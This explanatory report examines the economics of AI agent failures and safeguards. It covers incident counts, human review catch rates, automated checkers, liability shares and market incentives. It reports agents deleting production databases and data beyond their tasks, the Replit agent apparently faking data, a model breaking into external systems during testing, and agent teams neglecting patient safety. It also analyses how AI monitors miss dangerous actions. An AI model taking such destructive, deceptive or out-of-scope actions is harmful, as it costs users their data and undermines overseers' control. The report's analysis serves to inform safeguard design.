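The PocketOS deletion was dangerous because it was irreversible. The same mistake through Railway's dashboard would have been a nuisance, because Crane could have undone it within 48 hours. Xu and colleagues also found that irreversibility was the most important part of their score for agent risk. Without it, the score's rank correlation fell from 0.948 to 0.751, a larger drop than from removing the breadth of the possible damage or the agent's uncertainty. However, their formula multiplies everything else by irreversibility, which partly explains the result. They also couldn't check the result against past insurance claims, because no claims history exists yet for agents.

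The PocketOS agent was able to do damage unrelated to its small task because its access was too broad. It did not need access to live storage to fix a problem in staging, and a token that could only manage domains could not have deleted a database.

A faster alarm would have done very little for PocketOS, because the deletion took nine seconds and Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes anyway. It would have helped in Anthropic's tests, where each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. That left plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was watching the runs live. Anthropic found three incidents in July, up to three months after they happened, and the January incident only in August. The two victims it was initially able to reach hadn't noticed anything.

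### The same deletion with and without a backup

In the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, a copy that the agent couldn't reach saved the data. This was partly luck for DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, because their hosts had kept those copies for themselves. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* also cites a Tom's Hardware report of an unsupervised agent that deleted a television show's entire edit weeks before release. That agent made much the same kind of mistake as the one at PocketOS, but the backup failed, so the production team lost months of work and had to edit the show again.

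Even at the same host, some deletions can be easier to reverse than others. In a post on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole storage volume. Deleting the volume was therefore easier to reverse, although it looks more drastic. The customer doesn't blame an agent, but an agent with database access could issue the same command.

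The effect on the break-even failure rate can be large. Suppose a deletion by the hypothetical refund agent costs 10,000 dollars if a backup works and 1 million if it doesn't. With a backup that works 90 per cent of the time, the average cost is

$$0.9 \times 10{,}000 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 109{,}000$$

With a backup that works 99 per cent of the time, the expected cost of a failure is 19,900 dollars. At a net saving of 4.30 dollars a ticket, the break-even failure rate rises from about one in 25,000 tickets to one in 4,600, with no change to the model. A developer can't calculate this for its customers because it doesn't know whose backups work. Many deployers probably don't know either, because a backup that nobody has tried to restore may be out of date, as Crane's was by three months.

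### How incident databases count

Counts of agent failures differ mostly because different groups count different things. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched 3,754 records in two public databases and kept 695 incidents in which an agent caused a real failure or harm in its dealings with people. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44, because it includes only agents that acted clearly against their users' intentions. StackGen, which sells software for running IT operations, examined almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine cases since 2025 in which agents destroyed data or live systems, according to Channel Dive. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds with risks that companies had disclosed to US investors.

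| Source | Incidents | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Whose Risks Count?* | 1,901 | AI incidents of any kind linked to listed companies |
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | 695 | Failures or harms in people's dealings with agents |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | 44 | Agents acting clearly against the user's intention |
| StackGen | At least 9 | Agents destroying data or live systems |

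*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates harm that a real party suffered from harm that researchers only showed to be possible, which would help any of these counts. The Replit deletion belongs in the first group. A crafted email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data belongs in the second, because nobody documented a customer it harmed.

The databases miss many cases. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. The second database contained 30 per cent of the first one's cases. If it contains the same share of all such incidents, there are about 16 ÷ 0.3 = 53, of which the two databases together hold 30. This is a rough estimate from a tiny sample. The true number is probably higher, because both databases rely on public reports and tend to include the same well-known cases, although matching by title may have missed some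 overlap, which would make the estimate too high.

Failures that nobody publicises don't enter the estimate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the database has to find the report and judge it relevant. If each filter let through 70 per cent of cases, only 12 per cent would reach the database. Acute, dramatic cases with vocal English-speaking victims are the most likely to get through. Losses like those of Lemkin and Crane, both founders who posted about them on X, are therefore more likely to be included than those of a firm whose agent quietly sends wrong refunds for a year.

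*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI increases incident reporting, while familiarity reduces it, so the number of recorded incidents could rise or fall without any change in how often agents fail.

Entries can also be wrong about the size of the loss. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss and doesn't mention the recovery. The Meta break-in has two entries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems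 During Testing* (2026) classifies the same event as harm to property. Anyone who estimated $D$ from these entries would count the Meta break-in twice and count the data recovered in the other two incidents as lost.

Figures for financial losses are mostly missing. *Whose Risks Count?* had data on what companies disclosed but not on what incidents cost them, so it could not establish whether an undisclosed incident was cheap or an expensive one the company had kept quiet.

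The number of tasks attempted is also missing, except in a few cases such as Anthropic's first review. Its three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or one in about 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to how the models behave once the conditions for a break-in are present. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, with a misconfiguration and no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent of the time. The overall rate was probably low more because tests seldom went wrong in this way than because the models showed restraint.

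Deployers hold much of the missing data. Srivastava and Sah recommend logging near misses (failures that someone caught before they took effect) and using companies' private audit records to find out how often their systems fail. They point to aviation's mature system for confidential reports. Compulsory reporting is also starting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Such reports should make the causes of these incidents clearer, but they won't include the failures that a backup or a reviewer stopped. A deployer would need data on those failures to work out what the protections are worth.

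## What human review, limited permissions and monitoring buy

A safeguard can make an agent fail less often, stop a failure before it takes effect, or limit the damage. Each lowers one of the three terms that Srivastava and Sah multiply to get expected loss. Halving any term halves the loss, so a deployer can start with whichever is cheapest to reduce.

| Safeguard | What it mainly lowers | Main cost | Where it stops working |
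|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Chance that a failure takes effect | Reviewers' time | Reviewers approve without reading |
| Read-only access | Chance that a failure takes effect | A person must carry out each action | The person follows bad advice |
| Sandbox | Chance that a failure takes effect | Set-up and upkeep | Tasks that need live systems |
| Automated check before an action | Chance that a failure takes effect | Computing, and harmless actions blocked | Mistakes that the checker shares with the agent |
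| Spending limit | Severity | Larger cases go to staff | Many small losses |
| Backup and undo | Severity | Storage and practice restores | Payments, messages and leaked data |
| Alarm after an action | Severity | Staff on call | Damage done in seconds |
| Handing over when unsure | Failure rate on the tasks the agent keeps | Staff time on the rest | Confident mistakes |

One safeguard can make another not worth buying. At one tail failure in 10,000 tickets, the hypothetical refund agent's expected loss is 10 dollars a ticket, so a reviewer who costs 1.50 dollars a ticket and stops 90 per cent of these failures prevents 9 dollars of expected loss. But if the deployer first limits the worst failure to 10,000 dollars, the expected loss falls to 1 dollar a ticket, and the same reviewer prevents only 90 cents of it. Srivastava and Sah's rule is to divide a safety budget so that the last dollar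 spent on each safeguard prevents the same amount of loss. A deployer that buys every safeguard in the table is probably overpaying, unless one bad failure could bankrupt it.

### Limits on what the agent can do

An agent with read-only access can look things up and recommend an action, but a person has to carry it out. The agent can't delete a database, though it can still mislead someone, as Amazon's AI tool did when an engineer followed its outdated advice. If the refund agent had read-only access, a clerk would have to send every payment, which would use up much of the saving.

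A sandbox is a closed environment from which the agent's actions can't reach live systems. It suits writing code, which someone can inspect before it goes live, but not issuing refunds, since the agent has to make a real payment to complete the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox also fails if someone misconfigures it, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

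A spending limit caps the damage from one payment. If the deployer caps refunds at 50 dollars and one ticket in 20 asks for more, sending those tickets to a clerk gives up 4.30 dollars on each, or about 22 cents averaged over all tickets. The deployer also needs a daily limit, because an agent can make thousands of small wrong payments. Neither limit protects the payment records, so the deployer also needs to restrict write access to them.

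How much a backup helps depends on the action. Xu and colleagues score the irreversibility of actions from 0 (reading) to 1 (permanent deletion). Changing a file under version control scores 0.10, deleting something that can be restored 0.70, sending an email 0.80 and completing a payment 0.90. Xu and colleagues set these scores by judgement rather than measurement, and advise deployers to change any that don't fit their own backups or approval steps.

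An alarm limits damage that builds up over time. If a faulty agent sends 40 wrong 50-dollar refunds an hour, the deployer loses 500 dollars if it stops the agent after 15 minutes and 32,000 dollars if it takes 16 hours. Someone must also be able to act on the alarm. Srivastava and Sah rate a system's automation by the worst of three features: who makes the decision, how hard it is to override, and how slowly staff detect a failure. A faster alarm therefore doesn't improve the rating if nobody can stop the agent.

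Having an agent hand over to a person when it is unsure takes little of people's time if it asks about the right tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. This safeguard also can't catch mistakes when the agent is confident it is right.

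### How deployers narrow the task

Companies with agents in production seem to get reliability mostly by giving the agents less freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so most figures come from fewer than 86 people.

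Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68 per cent said their agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47 per cent said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agent, 74 per cent have people check its output, 52 per cent use a language model as a judge and 42 per cent use fixed rules (some use several methods). Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparing versions in live use.

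When asked for their top development priority, 38 per cent of respondents chose "core technical performance", 17 per cent chose compliance and 3 per cent chose governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle. That is plausible, but "core technical performance" also includes robustness and scalability, so we don't know how many would have chosen reliability alone.

The teams interviewed narrow their agents' tasks. Sixteen of the 20 agents follow a workflow that people laid out in advance. One, which prepares requests for insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works autonomously within each step but can't change the order or the goal. Another investigates outages and writes bug reports for engineers without changing the live system. Some agents can write code, but only in a sandbox,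 and the code must pass fixed checks before it goes live. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and that agent also works in a sandbox.

Short runs limit how far a mistake can spread. An agent that gets 98 per cent of steps right has an 82 per cent chance of completing 10 steps without a mistake, compared with 13 per cent for 100 steps. A person who checks every 10 steps can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it further. This requires about 10 interruptions on a 100-step task, and a check comes too late to stop a payment the agent has already sent.

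Many teams also release an agent to their own employees first. Mistakes then do less harm, even though the agent itself is unchanged, and experts are nearby. Employees are the main users of 52 per cent of the surveyed systems.

The study has no comparison group of agents that failed to reach production, so it shows what deployed agents have in common but not whether these limits made them succeed. The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks. The interviewed teams used 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and deployers may well let newer models run for longer.

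### When a review is worth buying

Review is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. A deployer can apply this rule to each action instead of reviewing everything or nothing. Suppose the refund agent fails on one in 10,000 tickets overall, but most failures come from the tenth of tickets that involve merging two customer accounts. It fails on 91 in 100,000 of those tickets and 1 in 100,000 of the rest.

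| Policy | Review cost per ticket (dollars) | Expected damage per ticket (dollars) | Net per ticket (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 10.00 | −5.70 |
| Review everything | 1.50 | 1.00 | +1.80 |
| Review only account merges | 0.15 | 1.81 | +2.34 |

Reviewing only the merges lets through more damage than reviewing everything, but the reviewers' time it saves is worth more than the extra damage. This works here because anyone can see which tickets involve a merge. The low discrimination scores in the Princeton study suggest that a deployer relying on the agent's own confidence to find risky tickets would miss many of them.

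Xu and colleagues tested this approach on 1,000 real records of coding agents at work from SWE-smith, a public dataset. They compared it with a simple blacklist, which intervenes whenever an agent deletes something or takes a database or financial action, and with the recommendations of a panel of AI models. The CVaR figures in the table are for the worst 5 per cent of cases. The figure for no intervention follows from the 72 per cent reduction they report.

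| When to intervene | Share of runs affected | CVaR (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | About 11,000 |
| Blacklisted action | 25.7% | 5,018 |
| AI panel recommends it | 51.3% | About 3,100 |
| Avoided loss exceeds cost | 18.8% | 3,069 |

The targeted rule cut CVaR by 72 per cent and intervened in fewer runs than either alternative. In one worked example, an agent fixes some date-handling code and then runs a migration, which rewrites records in a live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test, and the code edit is easy to reverse. The migration alone raises the estimated chance of failure from about 6 to 23 per cent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss for the whole task is about $6,450, while an engineer's review costs $80.

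Xu and colleagues measured only what the agents did, and all their dollar figures are assumptions. They assigned each run to one of four types of customer, with average assets between 2,000 and 250,000 dollars and review costs between 20 and 220 dollars, and used fixed rules to estimate the losses. Nobody intervened in any run. Instead, the researchers subtracted the share of the loss that they assumed an intervention would have prevented.

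The rule also has an advantage that no real deployer would have, because the same loss estimates are used both to decide when to intervene and to score the result. When Xu and colleagues checked their risk score against actual outcomes, in this case whether 5,000 coding runs had completed their task, it scored 0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the labels but not the size of the losses. The 72 per cent is therefore best read as what targeted review could achieve for a deployer that already had good loss estimates.

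The case for targeting human review doesn't depend on that number. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that use its models, Anthropic judged that 73 per cent had a person involved in some way and 0.8 per cent were irreversible. If that is right, asking for approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt people about once in 125 actions. However, a Claude model made these judgements, and Anthropic can't see what happens inside its customers' systems, so some actions that look reversible may not be.

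### How much human reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests, compared with 93 per cent in an earlier company figure. This doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Measuring how many bad actions reviewers stop requires testing them with bad actions.

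Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

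Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than the evidence justifies, could explain this decline, but so could boredom. The testers also had nothing at stake, so engineers protecting their company's database might do better. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace these requests with an automated check. Even so, 13.6 per cent is far below the 90 per cent assumed for the refund agent's reviewer.

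Other studies find that people approve things they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants wrote their own rules for what an agent could do. The agent still ran 148 actions in that group that went beyond the task, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. Their rules rarely helped, because only 26 of 140 settled a decision in advance and the rest told the agent to ask. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission request didn't make clear what the command would do.

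Some of this is due to how approval requests are written. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most show a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stating whether the user can undo the action. It also warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because users may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

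Users may review an agent's requests more carefully if it asks less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so they don't show that users catch 39 per cent of dangerous plans. Users reviewing a plan also can't catch an action that the agent hasn't planned yet, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

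Experienced users seem to supervise the agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic's February study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. This is reasonable when the agent edits code that the user can restore, but interrupting the agent can't reverse a payment it has already made.

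The refund agent's figures depend heavily on the catch rate, which is the share of tail failures that the reviewer stops. In the table, only this rate varies, and the reviewer's cost stays at $1.50 a ticket.

| Catch rate | Review becomes worthwhile at | Agent stops paying at | Net per reviewed ticket at 1 failure in 10,000 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 3,600 | +1.80 |
| 70% | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 11,000 | −0.20 |
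| 50% | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 18,000 | −2.20 |
| 13.6% | Never | 1 in 23,000, unattended | −5.84 |

If review catches only 50 per cent of failures instead of 90, it is the best choice for only a very narrow range of failure rates. At one failure in 40,000, the agent should work unattended, because review no longer prevents enough damage to cover its cost. At one in 10,000, the deployer should not use the agent at all. If review catches less than about 35 per cent of failures, it is never the best choice at this price.

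If a deployer believes its reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors but they catch only 50 per cent, then at one failure in 10,000 tickets it would expect to earn 1.80 dollars a ticket but actually lose 2.20. It can measure the catch rate fairly cheaply by planting errors, as Anthropic did. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. Planted errors could also keep reviewers more alert, since they would see bad requests more often than once in 10,000 tickets.

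### AI checking AI

An automated check reads each proposed action and blocks those that look dangerous. It costs little. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to testers, and its performance didn't change with session length. Anthropic has since made this check the default for most Claude Code users. Cursor, which makes a rival coding agent, has done the same for new users.

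In Anthropic's two-stage check, a fast filter looks at each action that the agent's standing permissions don't already allow, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. But the second stage also let more bad actions through. The full check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6 per cent for the filter alone. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

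A blocked action doesn't have to interrupt anyone, because the agent can often find a safer way to do the task. If it can't, Claude Code can ask the user for permission, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it goes back to manual approval. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's check blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines and that about 7 per cent of conversations involve an interruption. These figures show that the check is convenient, but they don't establish that it is safe, because Gomes and McPeak don't say how many dangerous actions it misses.

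If a similar check cost the refund agent's deployer 2 cents a ticket and stopped 83 per cent of tail failures, the agent would earn 2.58 dollars a ticket at a failure rate of one in 10,000. With a human reviewer who stops 90 per cent, it earns 1.80 dollars. The check would be worth its price at any failure rate above about one in 4 million. Nobody has shown that a catch rate measured in coding applies to refunds, but at 2 cents a ticket the check could stop a far smaller share of failures and still save more than it costs.

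Evidence from live use gives some support to automated checks. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

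A greater concern is that the checker, a second model, may make the same mistakes as the agent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An agent that does so has probably misread the request, and the checker may repeat the error. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that they can't influence its verdict, but this doesn't help if both models misread the request in the same way.

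People and AI checkers can also miss the same things. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5 per cent. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the automated check's, they would have caught about 16. Adding their review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

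With such an overlap, adding the human reviewer to the refund agent's automated check would waste money. The addition would raise the net value from 2.58 to 2.61 dollars a ticket if the reviewer caught 90 per cent of what the check missed, but would lower it to 1.17 dollars if the reviewer caught only 5 per cent.

### When agents work in teams

Adding more agents can reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, on the same software tasks. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below 1,000 dollars a patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose which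 goal to favour.

Teams favoured cost much more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's performance alone, or from the team's performance on another task.

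The teams' records suggest diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis runs, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

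Making the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system and could send work back. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, but closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

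The lead and the document seem to work differently. Appointing a lead made teams test and fix more. The document made their decisions more cautious but hardly changed how much they tested. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried ten consulting tasks, where an independent ethics lead had a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on those tasks.

The agents in each team all ran on the same Claude model, so the study can't show whether mixing models would help. It also measured how agents weigh safety against cost, not how often they make expensive mistakes. But a deployer that splits refunds among several agents could face the same problem. One agent might read the complaint correctly, another calculate the amount and a third send the payment, while none of them checks that the payment records still match at the end.

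## Why a deployer may choose too little reliability

A deployer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard will usually count only the losses it expects to bear itself. Let $\phi$ be its liability share, as a fraction of the total loss. Unattended operation is profitable for the deployer when

$$s - e > \phi\,pD$$

so its own break-even failure rate is $p^*/\phi$. A reviewer who costs $v$ a task and stops a share $g$ of tail failures is worth hiring only if $\phi\,g\,pD > v$.

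If one ticket in 10,000 leads to a tail failure, the expected loss from these failures is 10 dollars a ticket. Counting everyone's losses, the refund agent then loses 5.70 dollars a ticket when it runs unattended and gains 1.80 dollars a ticket with review. The deployer's own gain or loss can be quite different.

| Liability share | Deployer's net, unattended (dollars per ticket) | Deployer's net, reviewed (dollars per ticket) | More profitable choice |
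|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −5.70 | +1.80 | Review |
| 50% | −0.70 | +2.30 | Review |
| 25% | +1.80 | +2.55 | Review |
| 10% | +3.30 | +2.70 | Unattended |
| 0% | +4.30 | +2.80 | Unattended |

A deployer that bears 10 per cent of the damage from failures makes 60 cents more on each ticket by skipping review, while everyone else loses 8.10 dollars more. The deployer profits from skipping review whenever its share of the damage is below one sixth, even though review prevents six times as much damage as it costs.

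A deployer that bears 10 per cent of the loss from a failure also tests less. It would leave the agent unattended at any failure rate below one in 6,000, and showing that the agent meets this target takes 18,000 tickets without a failure. A deployer that bore the whole loss would want 180,000 tickets without a failure.

In principle, customers could fix this by paying extra for review. If they knew that skipping it cost them 8.10 dollars a ticket, they would pay the 60 cents it would take to get the deployer to hire a reviewer. A low liability share therefore does most harm when the people who bear the losses don't know about the risk, can't negotiate, or aren't customers.

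### How much a firm spends on checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a firm that chooses how many agents to run, $L_a$, and how much it is willing to spend on verification, $B$. A higher $B$ raises $s_v$, the share of the agents' work that the firm can verify. The model also has a measure of alignment, $\tau$, which is 1 when agents do exactly what people want. The amount of work that is both unverified and misaligned is

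$$X_A = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a$$

The firm pays a price $\ell$ for each unit of $X_A$. This price is a broad version of the liability share that covers legal penalties, insurance requirements and damage to the firm's reputation. For a given number of agents, the firm chooses $B$ to minimise

$$C(B) + \ell\,(1-\tau)\,(1-s_v(B))\,L_a$$

where $C(B)$ is the cost of verification. It keeps spending until another dollar of checking would save less than a dollar of liability. Higher liability or more agents therefore lead to more verification, and better alignment leads to less.

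Suppose a firm's agents do 100,000 tasks a month and get 1 per cent of them wrong, and that spending $C$ dollars a month on checks covers a share $C/(C + 10{,}000)$ of the tasks. If each unchecked mistake costs the firm 50 dollars, it should spend about 12,400 dollars a month, which leaves about 447 mistakes unchecked. If a better model halves the error rate, the best budget falls to about 5,800 dollars and the unchecked mistakes fall to 316. The harm falls by only 29 per cent because the firm also cuts back on checking. At the original error rate, the firm would spend nothing on checks if each unchecked mistake cost it 10 dollars or less.

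These responses follow from the model's assumptions, one of which is that verified work does no harm. That is optimistic given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. The simplified problem also leaves out the revenue that verification can add in Catalini and colleagues' full profit equation, and the conclusion that spending collapses as $\ell$ nears zero depends on this omission. If customers pay more for checked work, a firm with no liability will still do some checking.

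Catalini and colleagues predict that deployers will flood the market with unmonitored agents, but they describe this part of their paper as a sketch of the intuition and give no data on what deployers spend. They also say that one deployer's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that others can use. If so, even a deployer that pays for all its own failures may check too little, because it isn't paid for the benefit to others.

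### Firms that can't pay for the damage

A court can hold a firm liable for a whole loss but cannot make it pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with 30,000 dollars, who will treat a possible liability of 100,000 dollars as if it were 30,000. An electricity company with 100 million dollars might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, and might then spend too little on running it safely.

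The refund agent's losses can have the same effect if they are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, 99 in 100 tail failures cost 10,000 dollars and the other costs 9.01 million, for an average of 100,000. A firm with 2 million dollars can pay no more than that for any one failure, so it would pay 29,900 dollars on average. Its liability share is therefore about 30 per cent, even if the law makes it liable for the full loss. A firm with 500,000 dollars has a share of about 15 per cent, which is low enough to make skipping review more profitable.

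Shavell's model covers a single accident and leaves out future profits. A firm that expects many profitable years has more to lose from bankruptcy than its current assets, so the problem should be worst for firms with little money and poor prospects. Such firms also have little reason to buy insurance. In the 30,000-dollar example, seven tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the buyer would not bear without insurance.

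A negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took too little care, gives a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Proper care removes all liability under negligence, but under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. However, a careful firm doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen under negligence, so it may deploy an agent that isn't worth deploying. If the refund agent's reviewer catches only half of its tail failures, running the agent with review loses 2.20 dollars a ticket overall, but a deployer whose review counts as proper care would still earn 2.80 dollars a ticket.

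Lawmakers can require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that either requirement can improve a firm's decisions but can also exclude firms that should be allowed to operate.

### Buyers who can't see reliability

A developer that makes its agent safer needs buyers who can tell that it is safer. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to show that trade can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5 and buyers will pay only 0.75. At a price of 0.75, the owners of the better cars among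 these won't sell either. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

With agents, developers are more likely to neglect reliability. An informed buyer would pay for an improvement that costs $1.50 a ticket and prevents $9 of damage. But if a rival can promise the same improvement without making it, and buyers can't tell the difference, both agents will sell for the same price and the careful developer will lose $1.50 a ticket.

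An agent's developer often doesn't know its rate of rare failures, because measuring it takes so many tests. The developer is therefore less dishonest than the sellers in Akerlof's used-car market, who know which cars are bad, but buyers still have no basis for paying more for a more reliable agent.

Developers could at least publish what they know. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the 30 came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

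*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people cope with this kind of market. The 330 participants judged skin-cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Without information about quality, participants learned very little about how common the bad systems were. They delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its training data, improved results unless most systems were bad.

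The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for companies. Participants got a fresh set of systems after each delegation, so they couldn't learn to trust a particular supplier. A company that uses the same agent every day will soon learn about its common errors, though not its rare failures.

### Rivals and managers

A deployer that spends three months testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. This competition is most dangerous where deployers already bear only a small share of the losses. If the refund agent's deployer bears the whole loss, launching without review would have to bring in an extra 7.50 dollars a ticket to be worthwhile. At a liability share of 20 per cent, an extra 30 cents would be enough.

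Most of the theory about racing concerns AI developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Catalini expects similar pressure on companies that use AI. According to MIT Sloan, he thinks limiting AI to assisting people is unlikely to work because the competitive pressure to deploy it is too strong.

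Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Contrary to the two main predictions, players chose no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

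In a later exploratory analysis, players chose the unsafe option more often after their rival had done so. There is weaker evidence that falling behind also made them choose it more often, since this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The players bore the risk themselves, so if the response to rivals is real, making deployers bear the consequences of their failures might not be enough to stop a race.

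Competition can also make firms safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms that buy access to the same AI model and face fines or lose reputation when it causes accidents. A firm that reduces its accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The AI model's developer may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit.

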